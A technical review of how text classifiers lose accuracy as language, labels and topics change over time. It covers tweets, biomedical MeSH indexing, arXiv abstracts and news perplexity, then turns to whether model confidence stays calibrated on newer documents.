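Some years' documents are easier than others. Every RoBERTa model scored at least 77.8 on the 2019 tweets, and none scored above about 72 on tweets from any earlier year. Across all test years, a fixed model's F1 was on average 3.2 points above its first score. This apparent improvement comes from 2019 alone, and without that year the same calculation gives a loss of about 0.5 points. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and later tweets were longer and contained more names.

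Comparing two models on the same documents avoids most of the effect of variation between test years, which may be why the benefit of adaptation was statistically significant so much more often than deterioration. Each test used only ten score differences, and for deterioration those differences include the variation between years, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that a model keeps its accuracy.

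The loss from training only on older text varies by task. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) compared two training sets of the same size for each of five tasks on tweets. One set contained only tweets from before the test period, and the other included some from the test period. Averaged over ten pretrained models, scores without test-period tweets were 4.5 points lower for hate speech, 2.4 for finding names, 1.7 for deciding what a name refers to and 0.8 for topics. Scores for sentiment were no lower.

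The hate speech training sets also differed in their share of hateful tweets. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados matched the shares, the average relative gain in accuracy from training on test-period tweets fell from 5.2 to 3.1 percent. Two of the ten models did slightly better without those tweets. The researchers discarded training examples to match the shares, so the smaller training set may account for part of the change.

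A change in label proportions can alter a score even when the classifier is as good as before. Suppose a classifier finds 80 percent of negative reviews and wrongly flags 5 percent of positive ones. Its F1 for negative reviews is 71 if 10 percent of reviews are negative, and 80 if 20 percent are. The sentiment scores in the first table of results above are F1 for negative reviews, and Agarwal and Nenkova sampled reviews at random within each year, so a change in the proportion of negative reviews could explain some of the rise. When they averaged F1 over both classes, RoBERTa's score still rose, from 81.0 to 84.7.

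Training size is easier to control. Like Luu and colleagues, Agarwal and Nenkova trained each model on only one period, so that newer models did not also have more data. They also used documents from the training period to choose between versions of a model. In other experiments, they had found that using documents from the test year for this choice could exaggerate the benefit of adaptation.

Differences in what researchers collect and who labels it are the hardest to remove. The hate speech test set contains tweets from only eleven days in March 2015, and the collectors had searched for specific events. Ushio and Camacho-Collados looked for test tweets that models got wrong without test-period training data and right with it. Fifteen tweets fit this pattern in all 30 runs, and both of the examples they print are about contestants on the television show *My Kitchen Rules*. A model trained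 on other tweets from the same eleven days has an advantage here, so much of the gap may reflect knowledge of a few broadcasts rather than a change in how people express hatred. Baumgartner and colleagues found another collection problem that looks like ageing, a link between labels and dates in their protein articles.

### Tweets about gender equality and reviews of books

Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, controlled several of these factors. In each of three datasets, they kept the number of documents and the label proportions the same every year. The tasks were to tell whether a tweet supports or opposes gender equality (2014–2019), whether a general tweet is positive or negative (2013–2020), and whether a book review gave one star or five (2000–2018). They trained models on each year's data, tested them on every year, and averaged the results for each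 gap in years between the training and test data.

The results differed sharply between datasets. On the gender equality tweets, the best model, which used BERT, scored more than 10 percent lower when the test tweets were five years newer than the training tweets. The loss on general tweets was smaller. On book reviews, models did as well on later years as on their training year, and sometimes better, even across gaps of more than eleven years.

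Alkhalifa and colleagues link the difference to vocabulary. In the tweets, many words appeared or disappeared from year to year, and the vocabulary grew. The book reviews had a more stable vocabulary that shrank over time. The choice of model mattered less. Contextual representations scored higher than fixed ones, and RoBERTa generalised best across the three datasets, but the models' scores rose and fell in similar ways. The best model on same-year documents usually remained the best on later ones.

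The book review result may make old models look better than they are, because the averages for different gaps use different test years. The 18-year gap includes only a model trained on reviews from 2000 and tested on reviews from 2018, whereas the same-year average includes every year. If later reviews are easier, as a shrinking vocabulary would suggest, this inflates the averages for long gaps. Models tested on reviews older than their training data did lose accuracy, as we would expect if later reviews were easier. A fixed model kept its accuracy on later book reviews, but a newer one might have done better.

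The gender equality labels are also somewhat doubtful, because the researchers assigned them from hashtags rather than having people read each tweet. If people began using a hashtag differently, a label could be wrong even when the model's prediction was right.

### Biomedical articles and a changing list of headings

Papanikolaou, Tsoumakas and colleagues (2017), in *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, tested how time affects the assignment of MeSH headings. Their classifier used counts of words and word pairs, so pretraining could not have protected it from changes in terminology. In one experiment, the training sets all ended in July 2013 but started on different dates. The test set was the same 50,000 articles from the following six months each time.

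| Training articles | Earliest article | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | December 2012 | 55.9 | 36.2 |
| 500,000 | August 2010 | 59.4 | 51.3 |
| 1,500,000 | July 2004 | 60.0 | 56.4 |
| 2,000,000 | August 2001 | 59.6 | 56.5 |
| 4,300,000 | December 1946 | 58.6 | 56.0 |

Micro F1 pools the decisions for all headings, so common headings dominate it. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of individual headings, so a rare heading counts as much as a common one. Extending the training set back beyond 2004 lowered micro F1 by 1.3 points, although it nearly tripled the number of articles. More training data normally helps, so the oldest articles were probably misleading examples. Rare headings benefited from slightly older articles than common headings did, presumably because they had so few examples.

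The other experiment measured deterioration directly. Papanikolaou and colleagues trained a classifier on 500,000 articles and tested it on the next million, divided into 20 consecutive sets covering 2007 to 2013. Both F1 scores fell clearly as the time between the training and test articles grew.

The set of possible labels was changing at the same time. NLM adds, deletes and merges MeSH headings every year, and it also changes which journals it covers. It announced 456 new headings for 2008, and by 2017 MeSH had 28,489 in total. An article has about 13 headings on average. If NLM introduced one of them after the training data end, even an otherwise perfect classifier finds only 12 of the 13, a recall of 92 percent.

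A new heading can also change the correct labels for articles on old subjects, as "Tauopathies" did. Some of the decline that Papanikolaou and colleagues measured must therefore come from revisions to MeSH, but they did not separate this from the effect of changing language. Scoring the classifier only on headings that existed throughout the period would help separate the two, although indexers can also change how they use an older heading when a narrower one is introduced. MeSH indexing does not meet Agarwal and Nenkova's condition that the correct label be independent of time, so an indexing service has little reason to expect stable accuracy based on Agarwal and Nenkova's results.

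### Whether a shorter gap can do more harm

If language change causes the loss, longer gaps between the training and test periods should usually do more harm. Liu, He and Huang (2024) tested this in *Time Matters* on three biomedical tasks, using training sets of equal size within each task and running each experiment five times. They measured the benefit of adaptation by comparing each model with one trained on the test period. On two of the tasks, predicting diagnosis codes from hospital notes and finding protein names in abstracts, models trained on another period did significantly worse in almost every comparison. Longer gaps usually meant larger losses.

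Protein names were an exception. Liu and colleagues found the largest loss when they trained a model on a dataset released in 2011 and tested it on one from 2009, not when they used the datasets furthest apart in time. But their four "periods" for this task are separate datasets made for different shared evaluations. The 2011 training dataset covers infectious diseases, for example, and another from the same year covers epigenetics. The result may therefore reflect a difference in subject or annotation, and is poor evidence that language changes more over two years than over four.

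Results on historical medical texts are similarly irregular. Distance in time matters, but it does not alone determine which models do better. *Text Mining the History of Medicine* trained models on documents from one decade and tested how well they found medical terms in documents from another. On documents from the 1890s, a model trained on the 1850s scored 0.70 and one trained on the 1920s scored 0.64, although the 1920s are closer. A model trained on the 1960s scored only 0.51.

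The third task in *Time Matters* is answering biomedical questions. Models trained on early questions did significantly worse on much later ones, but models trained on later questions had no significant loss on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a single event, COVID-19. On COVID-19 questions from 2021–2023, a model trained on questions from those years had a Rouge-L score of 41.9. Models trained on questions from 2013–2015, 2016–2018 and 2019–2020 scored 37.6, 35.2 and 38.8, so the scores do not decline evenly with the age of the training data.

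### Where the two views still disagree

Researchers who expect a steady loss can cite much of the same evidence. Newer labelled data improved the results on all four of Agarwal and Nenkova's tasks, so even a model whose score stays the same makes errors that a newer model would avoid. In the invented example above, if the scores are percentages of correct answers, the 2020 model makes 19 errors per 100 documents in 2025 and the 2024 model makes 12. Alkhalifa and colleagues also found that every language model they tested lost accuracy on each dataset in at least one direction, towards older or newer documents. Comparing models on the same documents tests the effect of age more fairly than tracking one model's scores over time, because easy documents can hide that model's deterioration.

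The two sides can agree that newer labelled data usually helps and that how much it helps varies widely between tasks. They still disagree partly about which comparison is right, which depends on the decision being made. An indexing service that has promised a certain accuracy needs to know whether its model has fallen below that level, while a team deciding whether to pay for new labels needs to know how much better a new model would be.

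They also disagree about whether a modern pretrained model keeps its accuracy on documents written after all of its training data, including its pretraining text. These experiments leave that question open, though Ushio and Camacho-Collados provide some indirect evidence. For finding names in tweets, training on labels from the test period improved scores by 3.5 percent in models whose pretraining text included that period and by 3.8 percent in models whose pretraining text did not. Pretraining on text from the test period made little difference to the benefit of newer labels, but this comparison does not measure how much accuracy falls over time, and the models also differed in size and design. For a cleaner experiment, Agarwal and Nenkova recommend pretraining the same model on text from different periods and comparing the results on the same tasks.

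The evidence so far does not show whether losses on labelled tasks build up gradually or come mostly from particular events. Perplexity rises smoothly with time, but a pandemic, a longer character limit or a revised list of headings can change a classifier's accuracy abruptly. If such events cause most of the loss, retraining once a year will be too late in some years and unnecessary in others.

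## Whether new terminology causes the errors

New terms and wrong labels often appear together, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. A 2025 computer science abstract contains newer words than one from 2015, but it is also more likely to be about language models and may differ in style. Any of these differences could cause an older classifier to mislabel it. One way to judge whether terminology is the cause is to imagine the same abstract rewritten in the vocabulary of the training period. If the classifier would then label it correctly, the terminology caused the error.

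### Four ways a changed term can lead to a wrong label

In the simplest case, a document contains a new term that the model cannot use, but this does not always cause an error. For example, "Novichok", the nerve agent that poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in 2018, is one of the emerging words in the news articles that Lazaridou and colleagues studied. A model trained on older news may still label an article about Novichok correctly if the text also mentions poison and a nerve agent.

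When a word takes on a new meaning, a classifier can still assign the label that fits the old one. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) names "corona" and "vaccine" as words that appeared in radically different contexts in 2020. In older physics papers, "corona" often means the outer atmosphere of the Sun. A classifier trained on papers from 2015 might also associate "hallucination" with psychiatry. If such an outdated association is strong, it can outweigh the other words in a newer abstract.

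A synonym can also replace the term that the model relied on. In November 2022, the World Health Organization recommended "mpox" as the new name for monkeypox. A classifier trained on papers up to 2021 may have learned to recognise the subject mainly by the old name. If so, it loses that clue when authors switch, even though the disease and the correct heading stay the same. Liu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, try to correct such mismatches. For computer science abstracts, they use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to find the terms in a recent abstract that matter for its label and to list synonyms or older names for them. They then use these pairs to rewrite similar older abstracts and train the classifier on the results.

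Finally, a paper can be about a new topic that fits no existing label. MeSH had no heading for COVID-19 in 2019, so a classifier limited to that year's headings could at best assign a broader one, such as "Coronavirus Infections". Rewriting the paper in older words would not help, because the list would still lack a label for the topic. But the new name is the most visible sign of the new topic, so anyone who counted new terms in mislabelled papers would probably conclude that the name caused the errors.

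One term can cause errors in more than one of these ways. Older models had never processed the string "COVID-19", and the topic it named had no heading. A list of synonyms might help a model interpret the string, but the model would still need a new heading and examples of its use to label the topic.

### Predictive words in mouse genetics papers

*The TREC 2004 genomics track categorization task* (Cohen and Hersh, 2006) reports an early attempt to measure terminology change in a classification task. The task imitated the work of curators at Mouse Genome Informatics, a database of mouse genes. The curators use codes from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary that had about 20,000 terms at the time, to describe what genes do. They first have to pick out the papers that contain evidence for at least one code, and research groups built systems to do this automatically. The training set had 5,837 papers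 from 2002, and the test set 6,043 from 2003. About 7 percent of the papers in each set were relevant.

The best system scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while selecting every paper with the MeSH heading "Mice" scored 0.64. Cohen and Hersh suspected that the field's language had changed enough in a year to make other clues less useful. They called this change "terminological drift".

To check, they looked for predictive features in each year's papers separately. They removed common English words, reduced the others to their stems and added the papers' MeSH headings. They then used a chi-square test to keep the features that had a statistical association with relevance. This produced 1,885 features for 2002 and 1,899 for 2003. The Dice coefficient measures how similar two such lists are:

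Dice = 2 × (number of shared items) / (length of list A + length of list B)

The Dice coefficient is 0 if two lists have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. For the predictive features it was 0.25, so the two lists shared about 470 features, or a quarter of each list. The most frequent words hardly changed, with a coefficient of 0.96 for the top 100 words in each year.

Cohen and Hersh think it more likely that the papers sampled the topics too thinly than that the words that matter for the label changed much faster than the language as a whole. Of the 599 different Gene Ontology codes in the training and test sets, 448 belonged to only one paper. A 2002 paper about a rare gene function could add its vocabulary to that year's list when no 2003 paper dealt with the same function. The lists would then differ even if biologists had used the same words in both years. "Mice" would still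 be a good clue, because it applies to papers about almost any of the functions.

The statistical test probably reduced the overlap further. Cohen and Hersh set it to accept about 2.5 percent of unrelated features by chance. If there were 20,000 unrelated candidates, about 500 would pass each year, and few would pass in both.

To help separate the two explanations, researchers could split the 2002 papers at random into two halves and compare their predictive features, then do the same with samples of the same size from 2002 and 2003. If the overlap were about as low within 2002 as between the years, there would be no reason to think that terminology had changed. Without this comparison, the 0.25 is weak evidence of drift.

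### Vocabulary overlap and accuracy

Luu and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls as vocabularies diverge, which Cohen and Hersh did not. For each of their eight tasks, they listed the 10,000 most frequent words in each period's training data, calculated how much the lists for each pair of periods overlapped, and correlated the overlap with the model's score. The correlation was 0.84 for predicting the political party of a tweet's author, 0.79 for the conference of an AI paper, 0.72 for the type of a scientific term and 0.51 for the type of a name in a tweet. For the three news tasks, it was between 0.65 and 0.80. Only restaurant reviews had a low correlation, at 0.14, but their vocabulary and the models' scores both changed so little that there was little variation to correlate.

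These figures fit the idea that changing terminology causes the loss of accuracy, but they would probably look similar if it didn't. As the gap in time grows, vocabularies overlap less and accuracy falls, so anything else that changes steadily over the same years will also correlate with accuracy. In the political task, for instance, the ratio of Republican to Democratic tweets reversed while the vocabulary changed. Luu and colleagues also report the correlation between loss of accuracy and distance in time, which is higher than the correlation with vocabulary overlap on all eight tasks. This rough comparison doesn't suggest that vocabulary explains accuracy better than the date does.

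Overlap is also a crude measure of terminology. It counts a politician's name and a technical term equally, even if only one of them matters for the label. It also misses words whose meaning has changed, such as "hallucination", because they can appear in both lists.

The loss in performance also depends on the task, even when the text comes from the same source. Luu and colleagues used articles from one news dataset for two tasks, identifying an article's publisher and summarising it. On the newest articles, the oldest model scored 41 percent below an up-to-date model at identifying publishers, but only 9 percent below at summarising. The two tasks use different measures, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but a difference in vocabulary change is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

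*No Time Like the Present* (2022) examines the moderation of online comments over five four-month periods, with 5,007 comments from each. It compares ranked word lists and classifier performance across the periods. This doesn't establish that new terminology causes the errors, because vocabulary and performance can both change with time without one causing the other. Comparing pairs of periods that are equally far apart but differ in vocabulary overlap would be more informative.

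Luu and colleagues distinguish changes in language from changes in the relation between texts and labels. They say the two are difficult to disentangle and do not try to separate them, and they do not claim to have found the cause of the errors.

### Emerging words in the news

Lazaridou and colleagues looked at individual words instead of whole vocabularies. The table shows the out-of-date model's perplexity on the test articles as a whole and on their 287 emerging words, which were either new to the news or suddenly common in it.

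| Words predicted | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All words | 22 |
| Emerging words, all occurrences | 110 |
| First occurrence in an article | 695 |
| Second occurrence, first still in view | 76 |
| Second occurrence, first no longer in view | 2,719 |

A perplexity of 695 means the model gave the correct word an average probability of about 0.14 percent. At the second occurrence, with the first still in the model's context, the probability was about 1.3 percent, or nine times as high.

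The improvement comes from copying. The model predicts an article from left to right, and its attention mechanism lets each prediction use earlier tokens. Once "Novichok" has appeared, the model can give the same sequence of tokens a higher probability when a later sentence seems to need the name of a poison, even if it learned nothing about Novichok in training. But it can copy only from text still in its memory, which held 1,600 tokens in these tests. Once the first occurrence has left the memory, the model has to rely on its parameters, which contain little about the word unless someone keeps updating them on new articles, as in dynamic evaluation.

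When a word's first occurrence was no longer in the model's memory, the second had almost four times the perplexity of a first mention, although the two should be about equally hard to predict. This is probably because these cases come from unusual articles. The average article is much shorter than the model's memory, so only a very long one can mention a word twice that far apart, and the second mention may come in a passage about something else.

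New words are hard to predict, but a rough calculation suggests that they explain only part of the out-of-date model's higher loss. Emerging words make up about 0.66 percent of the test text. The out-of-date model's perplexity on them is 110, which corresponds to a loss of ln(110), or about 4.7, per word, so they contribute about 0.0066 × 4.7 = 0.031 to its average loss per word. The gap between the out-of-date and up-to-date models is ln(22.45/21.11), or about 0.062. Emerging words would therefore account for about half of the gap even if the up-to-date model had predicted every one of them with certainty, and for less than a fifth if it had predicted them as well as it predicted the average word.

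Most of the gap therefore probably comes from other words. Lazaridou and colleagues also compared parts of speech. Predictions worsened fastest for proper nouns and numbers, but common nouns contributed most to the overall trend because there are so many of them. So newly coined names are not the whole explanation, but terminology could still be a cause, since common nouns include many reused terms and technical terms that were too rare to count among the 287.

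All these figures are perplexities, which need not match accuracy on a task. Lazaridou and colleagues also ran two question-answering experiments. In one, the models received a news article from 2009 and a question about it. A model trained on news through 2008 and one trained through 2009 both had an F1 of 47. The answer was in the article, so the older model could copy it.

In the other experiment, the models had to name the holder of a government office in 2019 without an article to consult. Accuracy was substantially lower for models whose pretraining text ended further before 2019. The questions contained only an office, a country or state, and a date, so the older models lacked facts that rewording the questions could not have supplied.

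An older classifier may likewise have little trouble with an abstract that explains its new terms. But the experiment with articles covered a gap of only one year, and a model can find an answer in a text by copying a new term, whereas choosing a subject heading requires linking the term to the right heading.

### Extra training on words whose meaning moved

A stronger test of cause is to intervene on the words and see whether accuracy changes. In *Improving Temporal Generalization of Pre-trained Language Models with Lexical Semantic Change*, Su, Tang and colleagues (2022) gave BERT extra training on words whose meaning had changed. If this raises accuracy more than extra training on other words does, the changed words probably contribute to the errors.

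They first needed a way to find such words. An automatic tool extracted keywords from the documents of each period. For every occurrence of a keyword, BERT produced an embedding that reflected the surrounding text. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar embeddings, so that each group would ideally contain one use of the word. To measure how much the shares of these groups changed between two periods, Su and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

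JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where p and q are the shares in the earlier and later period, and H is entropy, which is higher when occurrences are spread more evenly over the groups. The JSD is zero if the shares stay the same. Suppose that "transformer" means an electrical device in 90 percent of its occurrences in old papers and a type of neural network in the other 10 percent, and that these shares are reversed in new papers. With natural logarithms, the JSD is then 0.37. If a word's two uses go from an even split to 80 and 20 percent, it is only 0.05.

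Su and colleagues continued BERT's pretraining on arXiv abstracts from 2021. When choosing which words to hide, they started with the 500 that had changed most (those with the highest JSD) and added random ones only if there were too few. They then fine-tuned the model on labelled abstracts from an earlier year and tested how well it sorted abstracts from 2021 by subject, such as computer science or mathematics. The table compares the F1 scores with those from hiding words at random.

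| Year of labelled abstracts | Random words hidden | Changed words hidden first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 2.0 |
| 2011 | 84.7 | 86.5 | 1.8 |
| 2015 | 84.8 | 86.5 | 1.7 |
| 2019 | 85.0 | 87.2 | 2.2 |
| Average | 84.4 | 86.3 | 1.9 |

The method also improved scores by 1.1 points for predicting the political party of a tweet's author, 1.7 for political comments on Reddit and 0.8 for identifying names in tweets.

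The gains are consistent, but the gain was slightly larger for 2019 than for 2007, which is not quite what we would expect if the gains came from repairing changed terminology. More words should have changed between 2007 and 2021 than between 2019 and 2021, so the model with the oldest labels should have benefited most.

The method also worked without recent text. When Su and colleagues continued pretraining on text from the same year as the labels, hiding the changed words first raised the average score by 1.0 point, from 84.5 to 85.6. A model cannot learn newer meanings from older text, so about half of the 1.9-point gain with recent text may come from something else, such as extra practice on important words. The rest is better evidence that learning the newer uses helped.

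Su and colleagues found that 902 of 1,000 sampled candidate words had hardly changed, with a JSD below 0.05. In another test, extending the list of hidden words from 100 to 1,000 changed the score by less than 0.4 points. They conclude that a few topic words and newly emerging words produce most of the benefit. That is plausible, but training on keywords in general could produce the same result.

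If the changed words were responsible, the gain should also be larger on abstracts that contain them. Su and colleagues split the 2021 abstracts by whether they contained any of the 100 most changed words. Averaged over the four label years, the gain was 1.6 points in both groups. They suggest that the abstracts without these words still contained others that had changed.

They also took the papers that a model had labelled wrongly and hid the 100 words whose meaning had changed most, or replaced them with random ones. The F1 on these papers, which had been zero by definition, rose to between 9 and 14. This is the most direct sign that changed words sometimes mislead a classifier. However, hiding or replacing any 100 words might have corrected some labels. The experiment needed a comparison with words that were equally common and important but had kept their meaning.

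The main results also lack a comparison with hiding important words whose meaning had stayed the same. They include two methods for adapting a model from one subject area to another, but neither is a substitute for that comparison. Both methods scored lower than random hiding. One of them hides the words closest in meaning to the labels, so choosing words deliberately does not always help.

Liu, Han and Huang intervene on terminology in another way, by rewriting older abstracts with synonyms. Before this intervention, their classifier had a micro F1 of 62.4 on arXiv abstracts from its training period and 45.9 on later ones. A model trained on the later period scored 72.2 on the later abstracts. The full method improved the older classifier's results, but it also selected which older abstracts to train on again, partly by how rare their terms were in the training period. That selection changes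 the mix of topics and labels in the training data, so the overall improvement does not show how much the synonyms contributed.

### Topics, label proportions and style

Thiago Salles tried to separate the possible causes experimentally in *Automatic Document Classification Temporally Robust*. He looked at changes in the proportions of the labels, in how similar the labels' documents were to one another, and in how strongly individual terms indicated a label. A factorial experiment can estimate the effect of each factor by testing every combination of their levels. The documents came from MEDLINE and two other collections, one of computing papers and one of news.

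On MEDLINE and the news articles, changes in label proportions and in the similarity between labels affected accuracy more than changes in terms did. On the computing papers, all three changes affected accuracy about equally for most of the classifiers. The effect of changing terms therefore depends on the collection, and in biomedical articles it may be smaller than the effect of other changes.

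This does not prove that terminology matters little in biomedicine. Salles measured similarity between labels by the terms in their documents, so some changes in vocabulary count as changes in similarity. If computer vision papers adopt machine learning vocabulary, for example, the two labels become harder to tell apart. The result also depends on the classifier. The four tested were older methods without pretraining, and the support vector machine was less sensitive to changing terms than the other three.

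Changes in topic are hard to separate from changes in terminology. Alkhalifa and colleagues argue that a study of time should control for differences in topics and annotator instructions, and they chose datasets collected and labelled the same way over many years. This removes some data collection errors, but people still write about different things each year, so a study using these datasets can isolate the effect of time without isolating the effect of terminology.

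*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) checks the mix of topics by sorting papers from two periods into 70 topics and comparing each topic's share of the papers in each period. In 39 topics, which contain 62 percent of the papers, the split between periods is no more uneven than 60 to 40. Other topics, such as dependency parsing and word embeddings, are more common in the earlier period. A researcher could match the periods by topic before comparing accuracy. But when a topic becomes less common, its terms usually do too, so matching by topic may also remove some of the terminology change the researcher wants to measure.

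Writing style is another possible cause. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 2010 data to tell human writing from AI writing. Its predictions on human writing got gradually worse between 2010 and 2020, while those on AI writing stayed fairly stable. The correct label for the human texts stayed the same, so a change in labels cannot explain the decline. A change in style is a plausible explanation in this kind of task, though the texts' subjects and vocabulary may also have changed. In the web collections that Thomas and colleagues studied, the mix of parts of speech changed along with the mix of tokens, which also suggests that more than terminology was changing.

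### An experiment that would isolate terminology

The most direct experiment would change only the terms in a document. Subject experts would take papers from after the training period, replace each new term with its closest older equivalent, and confirm that the correct label had not changed. The researchers would then run the old classifier on both versions. Some tests of newer language models on newly coined words use such swaps.

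Rewriting can itself make a text less natural, so the experiment also needs a version in which the experts replace the same number of ordinary words with current synonyms. These invented results show how the comparison would work:

| Classifier | Version of the later papers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Newer | Original | 82% |
| Older | Original | 70% |
| Older | Ordinary words replaced | 69% |
| Older | New terms replaced | 75% |

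The older classifier scores 12 points lower than the newer one. Rewriting ordinary words lowers its score by 1 point, to 69 percent, while replacing the new terms raises it to 75 percent. Terminology would therefore account for the 6-point difference between these two versions, or about half of the gap. The rest would have to come from topics, label proportions, style or something else.

The experts would replace a reused term with an unambiguous phrase, such as "false statement" for "hallucination". A new term with no older equivalent, such as "ChatGPT", would need a description, such as "a program that answers questions in writing". That description would give the classifier information the original did not spell out, so the measured harm from the name alone would be too high. Papers on topics without a label need a separate score, because no rewording can make a classifier assign a label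 it does not have.

The researchers would also have to report what share of papers contain changed terms. If changed terms lowered accuracy by 20 points on the papers that contain them, but appeared in only 5 percent of papers, overall accuracy would fall by 1 point.

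## Whether confidence falls when accuracy falls

When changed terms cause a classifier to mislabel a paper, it can still be confident in the label, because it computes its confidence and the label from the same learned weights. Lower confidence on such papers would reduce the harm, because an indexing service could then pick them out for review.

### A confident mistake in a word-count classifier

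Suppose a word-count classifier, trained on papers up to 2015, chooses between physics and computer vision. With two labels, only the difference between their scores matters, so each word needs a single weight. A positive weight points towards physics and a negative one towards computer vision. These weights are invented:

| Word | Weight towards physics |
|---|---|
| diffusion | +2.0 |
| noise | +0.7 |
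| model | +0.1 |
| image | −0.8 |

In the older papers, "diffusion" mostly meant the spreading of particles or heat, hence its large weight. It later became part of the name of a type of neural network, the diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. If a later vision paper contains each of the four words once and the constant b is zero, its score is 2.0 + 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 2.0. The logistic function turns this score into a probability:

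P(physics) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.0)) = 0.88

The classifier therefore wrongly predicts physics with 88 percent confidence. Its confidence in the wrong label rises as the paper uses the reused term more often. If "diffusion" appears three times, the score is 6.0 and the confidence is 99.8 percent.

Suppose the paper also mentions ControlNet, a method from 2023 for steering image generators. Anyone who knows the field would recognise a vision paper from that name alone. The classifier has no weight for the name, so it adds zero to the score however often it occurs, and the confidence stays at 88 percent.

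Confidence falls when a new term replaces a word that the classifier relied on. If physicists adopted another name for diffusion, a physics paper with the new name and the other three words would score 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 0. Its confidence would be 50 percent, the lowest possible with two labels, so a service could easily flag it for review. A reused term is more dangerous because it still adds its old weight, which can keep confidence high.

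### What changes in a neural model

A neural model can still use an unfamiliar name, because its tokenizer splits the name into pieces that affect the scores. In "ControlNet", the piece "net" might correctly raise the score for neural networks, or "control" might wrongly raise the score for engineering. The surrounding words also affect the scores, so "image" can weaken the association between "diffusion" and physics. The model may therefore avoid the word-count classifier's mistake, but it may still be highly confident when it is wrong.

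The last step is much the same as before. The model computes a score z for each label, and the *softmax* function converts the scores into probabilities:

P(label k) = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

where the sum runs over all labels. With two labels, this is the logistic function again. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a paper on an entirely new topic still receives 100 percent of its probability from the existing labels. Classifiers that can assign several headings usually compute a separate probability for each one, so all of them can be low at once. Each probability still depends on weights learned from older papers.

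Training can also make a network more confident than it should be. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that a network can keep lowering its training loss after it labels almost every training example correctly. The loss on an example is −log(p), where p is the probability of the correct label. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the predicted label. In one experiment on photographs, this late stage of training cut the error rate from 29 to 27 percent but made the probabilities worse.

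### Measuring calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the gap between confidence and accuracy. The developer sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total number. Suppose a single bin holds 100 papers from the training period with a mean confidence of 0.90, and 90 of their labels are right. The ECE is |0.90 − 0.90| = 0. Then 100 newer papers arrive with a mean confidence of 0.86, and only 70 of their labels are right, which gives an ECE of |0.70 − 0.86| = 0.16.

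Confidence fell by only 4 points on the newer papers, while accuracy fell by 20. Using mean confidence to estimate accuracy on those papers would give 86 percent. Pooling the older and newer papers hides much of the problem. The 200 papers together have a mean confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.80, so their ECE is only 0.08.

ECE has two weaknesses that matter for comparisons between years. First, it comes out too high when bins contain few predictions, as Brom (2026) notes in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. A small sample of recent papers could therefore look worse calibrated than a large sample of old ones just because it is smaller. Second, a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER*, a study of confidence that language models state in words. A classifier that gave 70 percent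 for every newer paper in the example would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to find the 30 mistakes.

Another metric, AUROC, measures how well confidence ranks predictions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A model can have a good AUROC even when all its confidences are too high, because AUROC depends only on their order.

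### Why a correction fitted on older papers falls short

*Temperature scaling* is a common way to correct confidence. It divides all of a model's scores by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together, which lowers confidence. In the physics example, T = 2 reduces the score from 2.0 to 1.0 and the confidence from 88 to 73 percent. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples kept out of training.

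Guo and colleagues argued for this method after finding that networks had become worse calibrated as they became more accurate. In 2005, other researchers had found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-label tasks. The table shows the ECE, in percentage points, of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested on text.

| Task | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| News, 20 topics | 8.0 | 4.1 |
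| Reuters news, 8 topics | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 6.7 | 2.6 |

Correcting confidence with a single number removed about half of the calibration error on the 20-topic news task and more than half on both film review tasks, while the Reuters task had little error to remove. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Their results therefore measure how well the correction works on more documents of the same kind, just as accuracy on a random split does for a model's predictions.

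In the one-bin example, the classifier is already well calibrated on the old papers, so fitting T on them gives a value of about 1 and leaves confidence on the newer papers at 86 percent. If the classifier has two labels, lowering that confidence to 70 percent, to match its accuracy, requires a T of about 2.1. The same T would lower confidence on the old papers from 90 to 74 percent, although 90 percent of those predictions are correct. No single temperature suits both groups, and the right one for the newer papers can't be determined from labels on old papers.

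A confidence correction fitted on old text can still help on new text if the model is miscalibrated in a similar way on both. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested corrections on altered text, though not on later text. Each correction grouped predictions by confidence and replaced each prediction's confidence with its group's accuracy. Converting the text to capital letters lowered one model's accuracy from 68 to 50 percent and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the original text reduced the error to 0.169, which was 63 percent of the improvement from a correction fitted on the capitalized text, which reduced it to 0.116.

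A second model was much better calibrated on the original text, with a calibration error of 0.056. Capital letters raised this error to 0.202. The old correction lowered it to 0.160 and a new one lowered it to 0.091, so the old correction reduced the error 38 percent as much as the new one. This fits the one-bin example, in which a model that is well calibrated on old papers has little error there to learn a correction from.

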